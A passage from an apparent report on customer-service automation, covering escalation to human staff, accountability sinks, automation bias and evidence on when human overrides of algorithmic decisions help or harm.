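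Some customers prefer to skip the software. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with a company. Nearly four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who dealt with an employee. But chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while employees had resolved 79% to 87%.

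The researchers then ran experiments in which people chose between two kinds of service and had to sit through three of their choices in real time. One began with a queue, followed by an employee who always solved the problem. The other began immediately with a chatbot, which failed with a known probability and then sent the person to the queue and the employee. If each stage takes 20 seconds and the chatbot succeeds half the time, the two take equally long on average:

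employee: 20 + 20 = 40 seconds

chatbot: 20 + 0.5 × (20 + 20) = 40 seconds

Each set had 11 such choices, and someone who cared only about saving time would have picked the chatbot about 5.5 times. To find out why people picked it less often, Kagan and colleagues removed possible reasons one at a time. In one version, neither option was labelled a chatbot and the second option always had two stages, so chance played no part. People still chose it only 4.47 times with short waits and 4.32 times with long ones. They were willing to lose time to avoid being passed on, which the researchers call transfer aversion. When the second stage depended on chance, people chose that option even less often. Labelling it a chatbot reduced its use further only when the waits were longer.

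Dislike of machines explains little of this. When the two options differed only in whether a person or a chatbot served first, 56 of 113 people chose the person in one test and 49 of 100 in another. A later experiment, in which research assistants played the employees in a live chat, found somewhat more reluctance to use the chatbot, so tests that only label the options may understate that reluctance.

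Showing people the average total time for each option raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, people were more willing to start with the chatbot if it told them when it had no solution instead of always offering one. The researchers estimate that such changes, along with faster access to an employee after the chatbot fails, could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy service.

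The average time can mislead a customer with an unusual case. If the chatbot succeeds 75% of the time, it takes 30 seconds on average, which is better than 40. But the woman with the torn shirt may know that it has almost no chance of helping her, in which case it takes her 60 seconds (20 + 20 + 20). Her reluctance to use it would then come from a sensible estimate, not an aversion. The participants had no such knowledge, because they had no real problem to solve, and their waits lasted only seconds or minutes. People may behave differently when a frozen account or a missed flight is at stake.

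### After the transfer

A transfer helps only if the facts that made the case unusual reach the employee. A summary such as "customer disputes condition of item" would again leave out that the parcel was crushed, so the employee needs the customer's own words and photographs alongside the record. They also need to know which rule produced the result, what the software has already done and how long the company has left to undo it. Otherwise, an employee might pay a refund that the software has already paid, or leave the coach passenger's case until Monday, a day after her flight.

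Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach their limit. Suppose one reviewer can finish 42 cases in a seven-hour day. In a simple queueing model, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to decision is:

1 / (42 − cases arriving per day) working days

With 30 cases a day, this comes to 35 minutes. With 40 it is three and a half hours, and with 41 a full day. If more than 42 arrive each day, the queue keeps growing. Some laws limit how long a customer may wait for a person, but a company still has to decide what happens to the case in the meantime. The bank could keep the fire victim's account frozen, unfreeze it, or let him withdraw a limited amount for food and rent until someone reads his file. A manager could shorten the queue by lowering the threshold. In the earlier table, lowering it from 0.98 to 0.90 halves the number of reviews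 and adds ten wrong decisions a day.

The software must also choose who receives the case. A general queue is the easiest to staff, but an employee there may see the same refusal and be unable to change it. Neither *τ-Knowledge* nor *PersonaChatBench* includes the person who receives the customer, so an agent can get a full score for transferring someone to an employee who cannot help.

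## Why frontline staff often cannot change the decision

An employee who takes over a case from software may believe the customer and know how to fix the problem, yet be unable to change the decision. The obstacles include a missing button in the software and the fear of losing a bonus. If a company removes one obstacle, the others may still keep the decision in place.

### What stands in the employee's way

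Some software does not let employees change a result. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a company where an AI system decides on loan applications. Consultants there can now neither alter nor reject the system's decision but must still justify it to the customer, according to a press release on the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. The University of Passau reports that one consultant recalled once having the authority to decide alone on a million euros. The researchers interviewed about 60 people at this one company, so the study shows that such arrangements exist but not how common they are. By contrast, HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found in its own project on lending that several people usually take part in a loan decision and often intervene in it.

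Employees may also be unable to see the reason for an automated decision. *Accountability sinks*, an essay from the blog 250bpm, describes a credit company whose plastic cards had room for 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team replied that such names were rare, so the company would reject those applications and keep the card as it was. The company did not tell the applicants why. The essay names neither the company nor the year, so this is only an anecdote. In such a case, an employee who sees only "declined" might advise the applicant to pay off her debts and try again next year, when she would be rejected again because her name is too long.

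Scripts limit what employees ask. Suppose the shirt company's script for a refused return requires the employee to read out the condition rule, offer a discount code and ask whether the customer needs anything else. The customer mentions the crushed parcel, but the script has no question about delivery, so the employee doesn't ask for a photograph. A script reduces the risk that an employee will improvise and promise something the company won't honour. But if the people who designed the return form also wrote the script, it probably leaves out the same cases.

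A target for the length of calls makes unusual cases expensive for the employee who takes them. Suppose a call centre expects an average of 6 minutes over 50 calls a day, which is 300 minutes in all. Helping the airline passenger who travelled by coach takes 30 minutes, because the employee has to telephone the airport. To stay on target, the employee must finish each of the other 49 calls in:

(300 − 30) / 49 ≈ 5.5 minutes

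If an employee spends extra time on one passenger's unusual case, every other customer that day gets half a minute less, so it is much easier to tell the passenger to write to customer relations. A monthly limit on refunds has a similar effect, because an employee who has reached it has a reason to refuse the next customer, whatever the circumstances.

In *Digitalization of relational space in the service triangle*, Carreri, Gosetti and Masiero (2023) found that targets put heavy pressure on staff at a large Italian bank they call Big Group. They interviewed 16 frontline employees, including some who served customers only by telephone and computer, and held focus groups with union representatives. Each month, the bank used algorithms to give every employee a list of customers to call and products to offer them. It ranked branches by sales every day and raised a branch's target when the branch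 came close to meeting it. Managers sent messages during the day to people who had sold nothing. One employee worried about spending twenty minutes scanning documents, because the messaging program would show him as away from his computer.

The researchers worked with one of Italy's largest unions and did not examine the managers' or customers' side, so this is mainly the employees' account. The targets were also for sales, not refunds or call length. Still, an employee whose manager counts sales has little reason to spend an hour on a problem that will not lead to a sale.

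Many people who answer a company's phones work for a contractor. Suppose the shirt company pays a contractor $4 a call and gives the contractor's staff a login that lets them see orders but not issue refunds. The contractor earns $12 from a customer who has to call three times, but only $4 from one who gets her refund on the first call. The staff may hear about torn sleeves every week, but their manager has no part in writing the returns policy. If the contract does not require the contractor to report such complaints, the shirt company may never hear of them.

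Even employees who can override an automated decision may be afraid to do so. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment, described in ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*. Participants chose whether to follow an AI model's recommendation, and managers then set their bonuses. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* reports that managers penalised people who departed from the recommendation, even when they had made a better decision. According to the same article, fear of such penalties leads employees to follow advice they think is wrong.

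A laboratory bonus matters less than a job, but company records could create the same fear. If an employee overrides a refusal and the customer turns out to have lied, the log shows the employee's name, but if the employee leaves a wrong refusal in place, the log shows only that the software refused. An employee who is right nine times out of ten will make about two mistakes in twenty overrides, and a manager looking for losses will find those two more easily than the eighteen correct overrides.

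Finally, employees who seldom judge cases may lose the ability to do so. In one of Carreri and colleagues' focus groups, bank staff remembered coworkers with degrees in economics or law who could tell whether the bank should lend to a particular entrepreneur. "Now there's a machine that does all this," one of them said. But the bank still needed this knowledge. A 59-year-old employee who dealt with companies found businesses on his lists that had already gone bankrupt, one of them twice. He said that many offices did not check their lists. If the bank hires his successors to sell from the lists, it may have nobody left who would notice such errors.

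### Where the discretion went

Lipsky argued in 1980 that street-level bureaucrats use discretion to fill gaps in policy, and that their habits and shortcuts become the policy people experience. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced what happened to this discretion in two Dutch public services as computers took over the work.

Officials at one student grants service originally knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, an official estimated their income. The service introduced computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated required it to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, they typed in the students' forms and the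 computer decided without them. In the late 1990s, students began to enter the data themselves, and an employee assessed an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a move from street-level to screen-level and then to system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the discretion belongs to the designers, lawyers and programmers who turn the law into software, because they have to decide what its vague terms mean. In the student grants system, for example, they interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court did not accept. An official who misread those rules would have affected only the students whose files he handled, but the designers' reading applied to everyone.

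In the second Dutch service, which handles speeding fines, a public prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved to fixed fines, which a computer issues from camera records. The law then no longer allowed the reduction, and the collection agency had no procedure for it.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large organisations that process thousands of similar cases. They expect officials to lose the most discretion where the law sets if-then rules, and less where it only lists interests that an official must weigh. By that test, staff at a returns desk should lose their discretion sooner than staff who settle complicated insurance claims.

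Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, doubt that rules can remove discretion from the rest of an organisation. They start from the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, whose factories had rules for almost everything but could not set rules for repairing a broken machine. Only the maintenance workers could do the repairs, which gave them unofficial power over the factory. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that people similarly gain discretion where it is uncertain how an algorithm works, or where the algorithm needs someone's judgment to produce a usable result.

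Pääkkönen and colleagues reinterpret three earlier studies to illustrate their argument. Judges in American courts could ignore or criticise software that predicted reoffending, and did so, because no legal tradition established how much weight to give it. In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing by their answers to a survey. The workers who recorded the answers interpreted them differently, so they influenced who received a home although they officially decided nothing. On websites where people do small tasks for pay, workers exchange advice about which answers the automated checks accept. These cases do not test the argument, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

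The airline's gate agent had this kind of unofficial power when choosing a status for the coach passenger, and so did the employees of the Italian bank. One bank employee explained that he might call a customer who was on his list for accident insurance, learn that the customer's car insurance was about to expire, and sell car insurance instead.

Such workarounds are a poor substitute for the authority to correct a decision. They are possible only where the software happens to allow them, and they hide the problem. If the gate agent enters "flown", the passenger keeps her return flight, but the airline's database records an ordinary journey and nobody learns that the system needs a status for coaches.

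### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that keeps the complaints of people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. He writes that a sink has to "break a link" between the affected person's response and the way the system operates.

In one example, an airline gives a passenger's seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant cannot reverse the decision, and company policy prevents the passenger from speaking to anyone who can. She can shout at the attendant, who did not make the rule, or walk away angry, but either way the person who made the rule does not hear her complaint.

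An employee in an accountability sink may still be able to offer the customer something. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, describes a hypothetical hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find that her room is not ready, and the clerk has the discretion to offer her a voucher. But the clerk cannot get the room cleaned, and the executive who made the cut will not learn that the guest had nowhere to sleep.

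The *Accountability sinks* essay on 250bpm quotes Davies's most extreme example at length. In April 1999, a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, without import papers. The airport could not send them on to the buyer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and send them back. The Dutch agriculture department ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put them into an industrial shredder built for newly hatched chicks. The people who created this procedure seem to have expected to use it rarely, and mainly as a threat to make shippers careful with their paperwork.

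KLM later called the order unethical and said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies argues that the system's only safeguard was a vague hope that staff would refuse an order if its consequences looked grotesque enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect people to obey 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth, and he doubts that anyone had told them they were supposed to.

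It is harder to establish whether organisations create such sinks on purpose. The 250bpm essay argues that formal procedures are at heart a way to avoid responsibility rather than to work efficiently. Two cases support this view. The credit company's business team heard about the long names and chose to reject the applicants. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines at first believed that the public should not be able to contact it, and left its telephone number off the penalty notices.

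Other sinks arose without such a decision. Bovens and Zouridis found that Dutch politicians approved new rules and computer investments one after another, but never openly debated whether officials should lose their discretion. At the electronics manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied, order processors corrected the software's wrong factory assignments by hand, and the programmers did not always find out, although the company would have benefited from knowing about the errors. According to the 250bpm essay, procedures save effort, prevent accidents and preserve the lessons of past mistakes, so avoiding responsibility can hardly be their only purpose.

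Outsiders can rarely observe a company's motives, but they can sometimes see how it responds when someone reports a problem. If a company adds a question about delivery damage to its form as soon as an employee suggests one, it probably never meant to keep those complaints out. The credit company also had the chance to make a change after a problem was reported, but it declined.

An accountability sink also protects the employee, because a passenger gains nothing by threatening or bribing a gate attendant who cannot give the seat back. The 250bpm essay defends limiting accountability more broadly, using the example of a 1991 accident at Los Angeles airport. An air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared an aircraft to land on a runway where another was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she thought had happened, and nobody punished her. The essay argues that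 her honest account did more for safety than dismissing her could have, because it drew attention to faulty radar, interfering lights and the controllers' other duties.

Wascher's case is nearly the opposite of a sink. She was not punished, and what she knew reached people who could change how the airport worked. The gate attendant escapes responsibility because what he hears never reaches anyone who could act on it. Like the airport, a company can avoid punishing staff for honest mistakes and still let their reports reach the people who write its rules.

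Davies proposes restoring the broken link with ideas from Stafford Beer, a management consultant who studied how information flows between those who make decisions and those affected by them. A reviewer in Project Syndicate praises the book for defining the problem but finds little in it about what to do, and calls its conclusion "typical business-school blather".

### Blame without control

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, nobody should hold the gate attendant responsible for the lost seat, though people often blame whoever is nearest.

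*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

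Elish says that a moral crumple zone is more than a manager picking a scapegoat. It can form without anyone intending it, because the design of the system leaves a person in charge of something they cannot properly see or control.

Her cases are accidents that received heavy press coverage, and she writes that moral crumple zones are likely to form soon after such events. In consumer service the blame is smaller and more routine. The loan consultant has to justify the system's refusal to the disappointed applicant. The Italian bank uses customer feedback to evaluate employees. Suppose the shirt company asks the woman with the torn shirt to rate the employee who took her call, and she gives one star because she did not get a refund. The company has then recorded a complaint about its returns policy as a complaint about the employee. KLM did something similar when it attributed an "assessment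 mistake" to staff who had obeyed a government order, although its board also expressed regret.

### Why companies withhold authority

Companies have reasons to keep decisions away from frontline staff. In *The Empowerment of Service Workers* (1992), the management scholars David Bowen and Edward Lawler compared giving employees discretion with running a service like a production line. They thought discretion was most valuable where a company sells personal service, wants long relationships with its customers, and does complicated work in an unpredictable business. For cheap, simple, high-volume services they favoured the production line, because discretion requires better-paid and better-trained people, can slow the service down, and leads some employees to give too much away. Their article offers managers a framework but does not test it with data. Many services also fit both descriptions,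 such as an airline, whose work is routine on most days but highly unpredictable during a storm.

Bowen and Lawler also warned that customers may think it unfair if an employee bends a rule for someone else. Past practice at the Dutch student grants office lends some support to this warning. According to Bovens and Zouridis, officials there might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In other cases, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, which a computer could not have done, and decided that he could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson which found that official decisions were legally much sounder when software fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the software covered only part of the case and officials relied on it too heavily. Software that handles most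 of a case may therefore make staff less likely to notice the part it misses.

Refund abuse and impersonation raise a different problem, because a dishonest caller can keep trying until someone gives in. Suppose a thief telephones a bank, pretends to be a customer who has lost her phone, and asks the employee to skip the identity check. If each employee refuses with a probability of 95% and the thief makes 20 calls, the chance that at least one employee agrees is:

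1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An impostor can tell the same story as an honest customer who has lost her phone, so training employees to listen more carefully will not fully solve the problem. The bank can reasonably forbid all employees to skip the identity check, provided that the customer can prove who she is in another way, such as by taking her passport to a branch. The same reasoning applies to someone who calls repeatedly and claims that a shirt is torn, although the company risks much less in that case.

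These arguments support limiting who can change a decision more strongly than they support hiding the reason for it. A bank may keep its staff from seeing why it blocked an account, in case they tell a criminal how it caught him, but a returns desk has no comparable secret. A company can also limit who changes decisions and still let employees report that its form has no option for a crushed parcel.

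### Companies that brought staff back

Some companies have tried to do without many of their frontline employees. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

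In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated system to answer calls. The employees' union objected that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer them. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary, and let the employees stay.

Neither reversal shows how well the software handled unanticipated cases, because the bank's dispute was about call volume and Siemiatkowski spoke of quality in general. If software settles the easy requests, the remaining staff will receive a larger share of the difficult ones. They may need more authority than earlier staff had, and hiring people does not give them that authority. A new employee at the shirt company who opens the torn-shirt case will still see "refused: condition" and have no button to change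 it.

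## What happens when staff are allowed to override

Suppose the shirt company adds the missing button, which lets employees override the system and approve a return it refused. An employee can now refund the woman with the torn shirt, but can also refund the man who wore his shirt to a wedding.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Employees who correct most of the software's mistakes can still leave more errors than they found if they also change a small share of its correct decisions. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and employees review them all. If they correct 60% of the wrong decisions (120) and wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 right ones (98), the number of errors falls from 200 to 178. If they wrongly change 2% (196), it rises to 276. The break-even rate is about 1.2%.

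Some mistakes cost more than others, so the general condition is that overrides help if:

share wrong × share of those corrected × cost of a wrong decision > share right × share of those spoiled × cost of a spoiled decision

Suppose all 200 mistakes are refusals of honest customers, each costing the company $60 in future sales, and each spoiled decision is a $30 refund to someone who should not have had one. Before the cost of reviews, even employees who spoil 2% of the correct decisions save the company money, because their corrections save 120 × $60 = $7,200 and the decisions they spoil cost 196 × $30 = $5,880. But if each review costs $6, checking all 10,000 decisions costs $60,000.

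Reviewing only the decisions likely to be wrong is much cheaper. The last row below assumes that 500 customers complain and 150 of them were wrongly refused.

| Decisions reviewed | Right ones spoiled | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| All 10,000 | 2% | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| 500 complaints | 2% | 90 | 7 | 117 |

The employees in the last row are no better at judging cases than those in the row above. They do more good because 30% of the decisions they see are wrong, compared with 2% in the row above. They would have to overturn about a quarter of the right decisions in that group before they did net harm. But complaints also attract dishonest customers, so employees would probably overturn more than 2% of the right decisions.

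Some errors are so obvious that a person can correct them at almost no risk. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions automatic pricing programs that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01. The £0.01 prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000. In the torn-shirt case, however, nothing in the record looks wrong, so the employee can correct the decision only by learning something the record leaves out.

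### What staff knew that the software did not

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test of overrides at a car parts retailer. A program recommended which products to remove from which stores, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the program's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants' decision in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

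That average includes both products with mature or declining sales, on which the merchants lost money, and products with growing sales, on which they did better than the program. A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant who follows the car market may expect demand that does not yet appear in the data. For an old product, the program has years of sales data. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for newer products.

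In lending, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) found an overall benefit from letting staff adjust a model's recommendations. It studied companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit and use a scoring company's model to decide how much credit to give each customer. A random half of these lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommendation. Credit risk then fell more, and sales orders rose more, for these lenders than for the others.

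An earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), gives more detail about the 428 lenders. Their instructions were to use the slider to "incorporate your expertise and private information". They departed furthest from the model for customers they were more likely to have written comments about. One comment recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually, because the lender had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". The lenders also raised credit limits by more than they cut them, so they seem to have used what they knew mainly to help customers the model had underrated.

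In the draft, credit risk improved only for private firms with neither public financial accounts nor a social media presence, about which the model presumably had little data. The published version reports more cautiously that the effects were stronger for borrowers without social media accounts and in competitive markets. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The data cover only five months, the borrowers were businesses, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

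Employees also override for reasons other than having better information. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm sets which box workers use and the order in which they pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which on the whole made packing slower. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly, or the workers preferred not to try.

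Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance, while still letting workers depart from them. In a randomised test, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. A returns department could learn from its overrides in a similar way. If employees keep approving refunds after customers mention a crushed parcel, the company should probably add a question about crushed parcels to the form.

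### Staff who noticed wrong scores

The clearest evidence that employees can recognise a system's mistakes comes from a public agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff answer calls about possible child neglect and decide which families to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to predict how likely a child is to come to harm, scored from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

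A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. Staff did not know about the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

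Staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had mistakenly labelled that way. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The visits suggest they were right, since social workers offered services to more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

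The staff could hear the caller and look up the original records, so a faulty score was only one of their sources. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

The study has limits. Most of the score errors were small, and the researchers treated the recalculated score as correct, although it is also only a prediction. Staff still followed more than half of the mistaken "mandatory" labels. The fault made the tool misread facts in the official records, so the study does not show directly how staff handle a fact that no record contains. But an employee who listens to the caller can at least learn such a fact.

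### Overrides without better information

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. When the judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. Random overrides do a lot of damage when the software is usually right. If employees changed 300 of the 10,000 refund decisions at random, they would correct about 6 errors and add about 294.

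One judge in ten did at least as well as the algorithm, so an organisation might want to give the power to override only to the people who use it well. Those people are hard to identify from a few cases. An employee whose overrides are right 90% of the time still has a 13% chance of making four or more mistakes in the first twenty, so a company that judged its employees on so few cases would stop some of its best ones from overriding.

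A randomised experiment in car lending found that an algorithm outperformed people mainly on complicated cases, the ones it seems natural to give to people. According to *Rise of the Machines*, loans approved by the algorithm brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than loans approved by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones, people did much worse while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable.

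However, designers may anticipate a complicated case and miss a simple one. A loan application with an irregular income, two earlier loans and an old car as security is complicated, but the lender has a field for each of these facts, and an algorithm may weigh them together better than a person can. The collection for the man whose house burned down is simple because an employee needs only one fact to understand it, but the bank's model has no field for that fact.

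### Why people miss errors in front of them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system and look less carefully at other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. An employee who accepts the result "refused: condition" without opening the attached photograph of the crushed parcel has made a commission error.

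People can also trust a system too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop following it even though it is more accurate than they are. They then override too many correct decisions, whereas people with automation bias correct too few errors. A company could have both problems if some employees approve everything the software does and others distrust it.

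Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that almost none rests on evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were.

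Training staff and explicitly telling them to check the system are the usual remedies for automation bias, but Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after each. Even people who do not simply obey an algorithm may give more weight to whatever it emphasises. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave the risk of reoffending more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. There is also a basic difficulty in asking staff to find the wrong predictions of an algorithm that the organisation bought because it predicts better than they do.

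Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a bad system easier to defend. After a false facial recognition match led the Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies that had supplied the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the suppliers had chosen to use it, and because an officer was supposed to check the match, that choice got less attention. Car-rental companies use a milder form of this defence when they answer complaints about damage scanners by saying that people oversee them.

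### Green's remedy and its limits

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, by writing a report on whether the decision needs individual judgment and whether the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can make most decisions. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

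Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm would have to show that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before it could introduce the algorithm, and monitoring would follow once the system was in use.

The Allegheny study is the most direct challenge to Green's view of the evidence. He acknowledges it, but cites another study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Both findings can be true, because people may correct some errors and be misled by others. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real report of child abuse. Laboratory tests, where nothing is at stake, could therefore make people look either more careless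 or more independent than they are at work.

Another weakness of testing before launch is that test designers can include only the cases they think of. The shirt company might test whether employees notice a wrong delivery date and never test a torn sleeve. Monitoring after launch is therefore more important for unanticipated cases than Green's order of steps might suggest.

Private companies would also struggle to copy the second stage, because they have no elected body to approve their returns software. A company could still carry out the first stage and have a named executive sign the report. That would at least address Green's complaint that frontline employees take the blame for choices made above them. The report could state what share of the system's wrong decisions employees corrected in tests and what share of its right decisions they changed to wrong ones, since the company needs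 both figures to know whether overrides help.

Recent work on lending gives some reason for optimism about training. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with loan officers who received recommendations from an AI system. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the recommendations. This is consistent with the studies that Green cites, because encouragement can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

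### Reviewing a decision that comes with reasons

The people in these studies reviewed scores, labels and recommendations. An employee who reviews a language-model agent's decision also sees a fluent explanation, which may make errors harder to notice. Green reports that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong or the explanation has nothing to do with how the algorithm works.

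Language models can easily produce explanations of that kind. In the exception experiments described earlier, GPT-4o justified the same refusal differently for each ethical theory. An employee who reads only one of these justifications may find it convincing. The agent may also have misstated the policy, so the employee needs the text of the policy as well as the agent's account.

The Allegheny tool showed a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have helped, because staff who wanted to understand a case had to look at the original records. But they also suggest that if the tool had displayed its inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault.

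Showing an explanation later is one way to reduce its influence. Green describes promising experiments in which people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. At the shirt company, a reviewer could read the customer's message, look at the photograph and choose an outcome before seeing what the agent had decided and why. This takes longer than approving a finished decision, but the company learns more, because each disagreement points to a mistake by the agent or the reviewer, and a second reviewer can find out which.

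### Conditions for useful overrides

Employees are most likely to improve decisions when they have relevant information that the software lacks. The lenders knew their customers, the call staff could hear the caller, and the merchants did better where the sales history was short. As with a handover, employees therefore need information beyond the fields the software has already used, and they should be able to contact the customer.

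Using that information takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice. A reviewer with 400 cases in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each, which is enough to read the software's decision but not to call the customer. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year study of another agency, found that caseworkers had to repair the disruption caused by algorithms in addition to doing their ordinary work, without the time or resources to do it properly.

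Employees should also record why they changed a decision. *The Value of Man in "AI + Man"*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to the researchers' slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the lending decisions alone until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have had the final say again, with the model's help. *Discussion*, another set of slides about the paper, lists what the officers wrote in their comments, such as a borrower's business prospects, family support, or an explanation for a lawsuit. A company can check whether such information was true and whether it predicted repayment, then decide whether to add a field for it.

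Requiring a reason can also discourage overrides if staff can agree with the software in one click but must write a paragraph to disagree. Such obstacles do not always stop them. In Allegheny County, staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. Still, a company could make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason for either decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions.

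A company also has to check whether employees override more readily for some customers than for others. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges used their discretion more harshly against Black defendants than against white defendants with the same risk score. Overrides seem to have had the opposite effect in Allegheny County, where later research described by Saxena and Guha found that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked at an earlier period there, found that introducing the tool had not significantly changed existing racial disparities. A company cannot assume from these results that its own employees will make its decisions fairer or less fair.

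The check has to include the requests that employees refused. Suppose 200 customers in each of two districts call the shirt company about a shirt that arrived torn, and all send equally good photographs. Employees approve 160 refunds in the first district and 110 in the second. A manager who reads only the overrides will find 270 refunds, each with a sound reason. She will see the unequal treatment only if she also reads the 40 refusals from the first district and the 90 from the second.

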